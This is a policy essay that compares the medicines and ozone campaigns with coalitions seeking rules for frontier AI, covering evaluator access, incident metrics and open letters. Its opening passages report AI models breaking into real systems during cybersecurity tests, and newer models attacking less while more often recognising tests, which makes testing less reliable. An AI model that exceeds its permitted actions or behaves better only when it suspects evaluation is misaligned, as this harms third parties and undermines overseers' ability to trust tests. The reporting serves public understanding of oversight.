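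Break-ins are harder to keep quiet because they have victims outside the company. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and Meta and Google confirmed incidents of their own. These gave campaigners real events to cite, but the evidence that explained them was in the developers' records. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment. Outsiders could not repeat the analysis.

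Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, went further by replaying an incident from one of its own tests with changes to the scenario, as described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. Newer models attacked less but more often described the situation as a test, which makes the improvement harder to trust. Campaigners can use such findings only if a government agency is willing to publish them.

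METR also investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that investigations like this should let readers form their own view. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for auditors or anyone else to verify. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outside scientists can tell good evaluators from friendly ones. METR described its methods in the Hugging Face report but withheld its prompts and code.

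### Access on the companies' terms

The companies have begun letting evaluators inside. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. It explained that it could not publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. In November OpenAI named four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms decide how much of what these people see can reach anyone else:

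| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | What the company could do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | The internal version of the report | Veto publication or redact any part |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information, but not stop METR from saying so |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November | Whatever the agreed scope covers | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

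METR has used this access to disagree with the companies that granted it. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), agreed with Anthropic's new rating of "low", but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

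In November, closer access gave METR more evidence for a deeper assessment, but readers could check less of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing what was missing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

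A diplomat who wants to use these findings must therefore trust METR in a way that nobody had to trust Attaran. METR has earned some of that trust by publishing unwelcome conclusions, but the companies choose whom to admit. Anthropic has also taken on the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way of paying them. An evaluator whose main business is selling AI services will find it harder to persuade sceptics.

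### Assessments that governments can cite

Two international reports bring the published research together. The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, was written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may choose the wrong rules if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof. It also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

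The UN scientific panel presented its first report at the Geneva Dialogue in July. Its members come from around the world, so delegates from countries without AI laboratories may trust it more than they trust a nonprofit in California. Neither the panel nor the body behind the February report can require a company to hand over data, and both reports have the same gaps as the published record. The February report also appeared before the summer's break-ins. These reports are most useful to campaigners as neutral text to quote in a negotiation, but the evidence that is hardest to obtain will have to come from other sources.

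### Harm that has not happened yet

Patients were dying while the WTO argued about their medicines. No one has died in the kind of AI catastrophe that safety groups want to prevent, and negotiators can always ask for more proof. The ozone treaty shows that governments do not always wait for it:

| Date | What scientists knew | What governments or companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere | Little at first; the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 |
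| March 1985 | Predictions of future losses varied widely | 20 countries and the European Community signed the Vienna Convention, which required research but no cuts |
| May 1985 | British scientists reported that springtime ozone over part of Antarctica had fallen by about a third | Began talks on cuts the next year |
| September 1987 | Nobody had yet established what caused the Antarctic loss | Agreed the Montreal Protocol, which would halve CFC use by the end of the century |
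| March 1988 | An international panel blamed CFCs and reported losses over populated regions | DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making CFCs |
| 1990 | The evidence had continued to grow | Agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000 |

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the treaty imposed real costs to prevent dangers that were still theoretical. He somewhat understates the effect of the ozone hole, which had alarmed the public even though its cause was unproven.

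Still, the ozone negotiators had advantages that AI negotiators lack. Scientists could test the proposed mechanism in a laboratory and use aircraft to look for its traces in the atmosphere. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring Americans about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. It estimated that the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion if the United States had acted alone. Few officials in Washington or Beijing believe that limiting their own AI companies would benefit their country if the other did not do the same.

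There is also no agreed explanation of how AI would cause the worst outcomes. Cotra, who takes those outcomes seriously, writes that it is hard to set a confident upper bound on the risk even a few months ahead. The summer's break-ins are the closest parallel to the ozone hole, a visible sign that scientists cannot fully interpret. They led 20 governments to ask for mandatory testing, but the major powers have not agreed to it.

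The protocol's parties agreed to a modest cut without settling the science first. They also agreed to review the evidence at least every four years, and they tightened the limits at the first opportunity. For AI, this precedent favours starting with duties that produce evidence, such as incident reporting, and reviewing the stricter ones on a fixed date.

### A price table for AI

MSF's price guide was useful because it put the same drug from several named sellers side by side in the same unit. An AI equivalent would report the same measure for several named developers. Some candidates are easier to obtain than others:

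| Measure | Can outsiders get it now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions per 1,000 tasks in a shared test | For released models, yes | Models may behave better when they recognise a test |
| Serious incidents per million hours of use by AI agents | No, because companies hold the totals | Companies that look harder will find more |
| Days of independent testing before release | Partly, from evaluators' reports | Long tests can still be poor ones |
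| Share of internal AI agents' work that a company monitors | Only through embedded assessors | Monitoring may miss the worst behaviour |
| Cost of safeguards as a share of development cost | No | Companies can count costs differently |

The first measure is the most practical, but finding rare behaviour takes a lot of testing. If a model completes n independent tasks without a harmful action, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Completing 1,000 tasks without a harmful action therefore rules out rates above roughly 3 in 1,000, and ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tasks. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a company whose agents carried out a million tasks a day would see about 100 harmful actions a day. These calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use, which evaluators increasingly doubt.

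The last measure most resembles what Cipla did when it named a price for treatment. If one leading developer published what outside testing, full monitoring or a pause in training had cost it, rivals would find it harder to say they could not afford to do the same. Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some training in 2026 to improve safety, so they probably have such figures.

Companies resist named comparisons most. In early 2026 METR studied the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Under the terms of the pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a company could drop out without public notice, and METR avoided comparing the companies with one another. Those terms probably helped persuade the four competitors to take part, but they left outsiders without a comparison of the companies.

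From the 1970s, CFC producers sent their production figures to an accounting firm, which published only the totals, and atmospheric scientists used those totals in their models. The EU's AI Office could likewise publish totals of the serious incidents that the largest developers already have to report to it. Incident counts raise none of the trade law problems of inspecting source code. The totals would show whether incidents were becoming more common without embarrassing any one company, and a developer with a good record would have a reason to publish its own count.

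## Who would join an AI coalition and whom it would represent

The medicines campaigners had different skills, so between them they could collect price data, run clinics and argue in court. Nearly all of them stood to gain from the same result. The people who want rules on frontier AI also have plenty of skills, but they disagree about what the rules should do, and many of the governments they would need as allies mainly want more access to AI.

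### The medicines coalition

Patients had the most direct stake, and they took risks that other coalition members could not. *Access to Medicines Activism* (Baker, 2020) is an insider's account by a law professor who has long worked with the American activist group Health GAP. In 2000 Pfizer offered South Africa free fluconazole, but only for one of the infections it treats and only until the patent ran out. In response, the Treatment Action Campaign openly defied the patent by importing a generic version from Thailand, and sent samples to South Africa's drug regulator. That December Pfizer agreed to a wider donation.

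Doctors at MSF knew from their own clinics which drugs they lacked. Lawyers gave the campaign another way to put pressure on companies. The Treatment Action Campaign worked with the AIDS Law Project to complain to South Africa's competition authority about excessive prices for HIV drugs, and the case led to several voluntary licences for generic makers.

Cipla stood to make money. Its head, Yusuf Hamied, first offered the three-drug combination for $800 a year at a European Commission conference in September 2000. Baker writes that the drug company executives sat in silence and the politicians did nothing. James Love of the Consumer Project on Technology then asked Hamied for a lower price, and the $350 offer that changed the debate followed in February.

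The governments, about 60 by September 2001, could expect to treat more people for the same money. Some, including Brazil and India, also had drug industries that would benefit.

The members quarrelled mostly after Doha. Baker dates the first serious split to the mid-2000s, when some activists came to rely on voluntary licences while others preferred patent oppositions, in which anyone can ask a patent office to reject or revoke a weak patent. The two methods can conflict. In 2006 Gilead, an American drug company, licensed eight Indian firms to make its HIV drug tenofovir, on terms that stopped them from challenging the licensed patents. The licences gave many patients a cheap drug quickly, but patients in countries they left out could no longer count on those firms to fight the patents. Gilead removed the restriction after Love's group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

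Campaigners later disagreed about priorities. As they took up drug prices in rich countries and reforms to how the world pays for research, some worried that they were neglecting patients in poor countries who still could not get existing medicines.

Partial offers strained the access-to-medicines coalition because the people they helped had less reason to keep fighting. AI companies can make partial offers too. An evaluator with good access to one company may still report frankly, but it has something to lose by joining a campaign against that company.

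### What the AI groups ask for

Campaigners on AI have published a series of open letters, often within weeks of one another:

| Statement | Who signed | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | More than 50,000 people | Ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | About 40 organisations, and individuals | Keep humans in charge of AI |
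| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies | US support for an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development |
| Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators, September 2026 | More than 200 academics, campaigners and evaluators | Enforceable standards for outside evaluators' work inside companies |
| Moratorium call, 29 September 2026 | More than 60 organisations and experts | Stop developing and selling frontier AI until governments and companies meet five conditions |
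| Centering Human Rights in AI Governance, October 2026 | 84 academics, organisations and technical experts | Base AI rules on international human rights law |
| Trust Needs Evidence, October 2026 | 141 academics, campaigners, company staff and officials | Shared international standards for independent evaluation |

The Future of Life Institute organised the first of these. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* lists religious leaders, politicians of the left and right, and five Nobel laureates among the signers. The institute is the best-known group concerned with extinction risk. Others include PauseAI, which organises protests, and ControlAI, which lobbies lawmakers.

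Rights groups start from harms that have already happened. The October letter on human rights came from MAP-AI, a project of the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, which brings together companies, academics and rights groups. According to the Association for Progressive Communications' *MAP-AI Open Letter*, 80 organisations and experts had endorsed the letter by 2 October. It welcomes the warnings from AI companies' leaders and staff but asks that they reinforce, rather than displace, concerns that campaigners have documented for years, such as discrimination, surveillance, the treatment of data workers and military uses that break the laws of war.

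The letter's signers ask governments to develop AI laws through open, democratic processes, even when governments feel pressed for time. They also prefer several linked initiatives to "a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator", unlike groups such as MIRI, whose draft treaty depends on a strong central body.

Other rights coalitions formed around single issues. Save the Children joined more than 50 organisations and experts in asking governments for ten measures to make AI safe for children. In Access Now's *AI Action Summit*, more than 200 groups and individuals called for an end to the use of AI in choosing and attacking military targets.

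Unions have worked with the extinction-risk groups more readily than rights groups have. Signers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and ControlAI. Public Citizen, the consumer group that fought the source code clause, also signed, as did the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. The coalition is broad by American standards, but most of its members are American organisations.

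Some employees of the AI companies want the option of slowing down later. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signers include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) describes these as tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. Senior executives signed the statement, so it probably asks for little that their companies would refuse. Former staff are freer to go further, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September.

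Of the groups in this list, the evaluators may be the most like Cipla. A rule requiring independent tests would bring them work, just as compulsory licences brought orders to generic makers. They also know how much a test costs and how long it takes, which campaigners need to know. But unlike Cipla, which could make a pill without Pfizer's permission, the evaluators depend on AI companies for access to their models.

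The groups rarely sign each other's letters. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compared the MAP-AI letter with the employees' statement and the two letters on evaluation. He found that the organisers had worked independently at almost the same time and that few people had signed more than one letter. He directs the Global Network Initiative, so one of the four letters came from his own project. The letters had more demands in common than signatories, as all four called for independent oversight and the three that were not from company employees asked for shared standards.

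### The call for a moratorium

The September moratorium call is the strongest evidence that rights groups and extinction-risk groups could unite. More than 60 organisations and experts signed it, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, reproduces the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). It is one of several signers from IFEX, an international network that defends free expression.

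The signers want governments to halt the development, financing and sale of frontier AI at once and begin negotiating a binding agreement. They ask companies to stop work on these models, and investors to pause funding and disclose how much they have already put in. The halt would last until five conditions were met:

- Independent assessors certify advanced models against internationally agreed safety and human rights standards, including working ways to contain a model and shut it down.
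- Companies disclose what they spend on safety, along with serious incidents, failed tests and corrective action.
- Companies must by law look for and prevent harm to people and the environment, and their executives can face criminal liability.
- Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as an AI system improving itself faster than people can contain it.
- Governments strictly control the use of AI in critical sectors, including health and finance.

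The text mentions experts' warnings of an "existential threat to humanity" and, in the next sentence, fraud, surveillance, weapons, misinformation and lost entry-level jobs. Almost any human rights organisation could have written the third condition, and a group focused on extinction risk could have written the fourth.

The call goes further than the Future of Life Institute's statement in one respect. The statement would ban superintelligence, which does not yet exist. The call's moratorium would also stop companies from selling current models that could cause severe or widespread harm, and hundreds of millions of people may be using such models.

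The call for a moratorium combines the two camps' arguments more clearly than it unites their organisations. The signers list their fields as digital rights, labour rights, corporate accountability, gender and racial justice, education, the environment and civil liberties, but not AI safety. The two camps could also disagree about when to end the moratorium. Someone worried mainly about extinction might accept a certified model that can be shut down, while a labour or privacy group would have reason to insist on all five conditions.

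Many rights advocates now accept that the danger is serious but disagree on the remedy. MAP-AI published its letter three days later, and its main recommendations do not include a halt. The American digital rights group Fight for the Future takes a position between the two in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). It distrusts the companies' talk of a pause but wants strict regulation that covers both past and future harm. The same day, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote to governments and AI developers about "unprecedented risks", according to CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026).

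### Developing countries and access

In 2001 campaigners and health ministries in poor countries both wanted affordable medicines. Developing countries' governments have less reason to lead a campaign for limits on AI. In contributions made before the UN's Geneva Dialogue, governments put help with building and using AI ahead of safety, unlike most other contributors.

Civil society groups from developing countries also worry about dependence. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* describes a joint statement from July 2026 by two coalitions with 45 and 26 member organisations. The coalitions said that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" dominate AI and control more than 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. A safety rule that froze the size of models could make that dominance permanent. Developing countries have made a similar complaint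 about the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons. The other members agreed to forgo them partly in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology. India considered this bargain discriminatory and never joined.

Countries somewhat richer than these face a similar problem. Uppsala University (2026) sets out two bad options for mid-sized economies without a frontier laboratory. They can rely on foreign models, which another state could cut off, or they can use less AI and fall behind. It also presents a third option, in which they pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build frontier models together. For a group that wants a pause, this would add another frontier developer, although a partnership of several governments might accept inspection more easily than a private company.

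The conflict is limited because most developing countries need to use AI rather than train the largest models. A limit on training need not take an existing model away from a clinic in Nairobi, but a ban on sales could. A health minister would therefore find the September moratorium harder to support than the Future of Life Institute's narrower ban.

Civil society groups have tried to combine the aims of safety and development. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* on the Geneva Dialogue calls for governments to build technical, institutional and human rights capacity together. That capacity could include people able to test AI models, which would serve both aims.

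### Governments that have acted as sponsors

Governments have sponsored parts of what campaigners want, but none appears to have taken up the moratorium as its own proposal.

Norway and Finland led the September 2026 call for mandatory testing, which takes some account of developing countries. In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the signatories call on governments to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits, and to give every region scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates signed. No Latin American country did, nor did India, Indonesia or Nigeria. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes that the United States and China were also missing.

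In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute to the leaders' speeches that week. He welcomed the calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building, but wanted practical measures to match the urgency. So at least one large extinction-risk group does not see help for poorer countries as a distraction.

The rights agenda has its own government sponsors. In June 2025 members of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that supports human rights online, issued the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025). Digital Watch's *Open Forum #75 Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* (2025) records that representatives of Estonia, the Netherlands, Germany and Ghana spoke when the coalition presented the statement. On autonomous weapons, seven states, including Brazil, Mexico and Panama, proposed a negotiating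 mandate in 2026.

Estonia, the Netherlands and Germany supported both the rights statement and the September call on testing, and could help combine the two agendas. The medicines campaign had the support of the African Group, a bloc with a shared interest and a spokesman in the negotiations. AI campaigners have friendly governments but no such bloc.

### Whom the campaigners speak for

Critics of civil society groups say that nobody elected them, that a few donors pay for them and that most of the influential ones are based in rich countries. All three criticisms apply to some extent to AI groups, particularly those concerned with human extinction.

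In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. The largest funder of AI safety work over the past decade has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and another large donor to the field. A diplomat who is told that these groups are independent of the industry could fairly ask about these ties, though they do not show that donors dictate what the groups say, and many of the groups criticise Anthropic.

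MSF gets nearly all its income from millions of private donors. The American Federation of Teachers has about 1.8 million members, who pay dues and send delegates to elect its leaders. An AI campaign centred on unions would be much harder to dismiss as a rich person's project. But many rights groups in developing countries depend on grants from American and European foundations or governments, so a hostile minister can call them foreign agents.

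Campaigners reply that they are asking for a hearing, and that unelected companies already get one. *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), reports that more than 45 organisations and experts asked the International Telecommunication Union for strong civil society representation on its new AI commission. They argued that rules shaped only by states and companies would be less trusted and less effective. That is a good reason to hear from outside groups, but it does not establish which groups should be heard.

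A coalition's membership helps show whom it represents. APC (2026) told the Geneva Dialogue that it has 73 member organisations and 44 associates, active in more than 60 countries. Coalitions also admit that their own representation is incomplete. After the Dialogue, five asked for wider regional consultations and better representation of marginalised communities and developing-country organisations, according to the Balkan Civil Society Development Network.

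The Treatment Action Campaign's members were people with HIV, who knew whether the drugs had arrived and could replace leaders who failed them. Extinction-risk groups claim to act for everyone alive and for future generations, most of whom have never heard of these groups and cannot correct them. The groups can partly make up for this by persuading elected governments, which answer to voters, to adopt their proposals. After the African Group tabled its own text in 2001, it was difficult to call the medicines campaign a Northern charity's project.

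### A demand they could share

A demand that held this coalition together would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe, help people whom AI already harms and give poorer countries something they want. The existing texts contain most of the parts:

| Part of the demand | Who has asked for something similar | What they would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report serious incidents | Signers of the September testing call and of the moratorium call | Whether the public sees the reports |
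| Independent evaluators get enough access | Both of those, and signers of the two letters on evaluation | Who chooses the evaluators and pays them |
| Countries without a frontier laboratory get trained staff and a share of the results | Signers of the September testing call, in part | Who pays, and which results are too dangerous to share |
| Trade agreements do not stop governments from requiring any of this | Groups that opposed the source code clause | Whether the United States would accept it |

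The Norwegian and Finnish text comes closest, since it covers the first three parts in some form and already has signatures from five continents. But it omits discrimination and surveillance, which rights groups care about most, and a company that ignored it would face no penalty. The moratorium call is stronger on enforcement. Its first two conditions, on certification and disclosure, would work as a demand even without the halt, and would then fit MAP-AI's preference for several linked initiatives.

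Under Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, countries that failed an audit could lose access to chips and export markets. Governments that fear being shut out of AI would probably see the scheme as another barrier.

The fourth part most resembles what campaigners won at Doha, because it would protect governments' freedom to act without requiring them to act, so it would not slow any laboratory by itself. Developing countries that resist source code clauses would gain from it whatever they think about extinction. The civil society groups that split over digital trade disagreed mainly about data flows, so a text limited to testing and inspection might avoid that dispute.

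Extinction-risk groups would have to postpone their demand for a pause, and rights groups would have to accept a first text that concerns only the most capable models. South Africa would be a plausible sponsor. It signed the September call, joined India in proposing the COVID-19 waiver, and fought 39 drug companies in court over its right to make its own rules.
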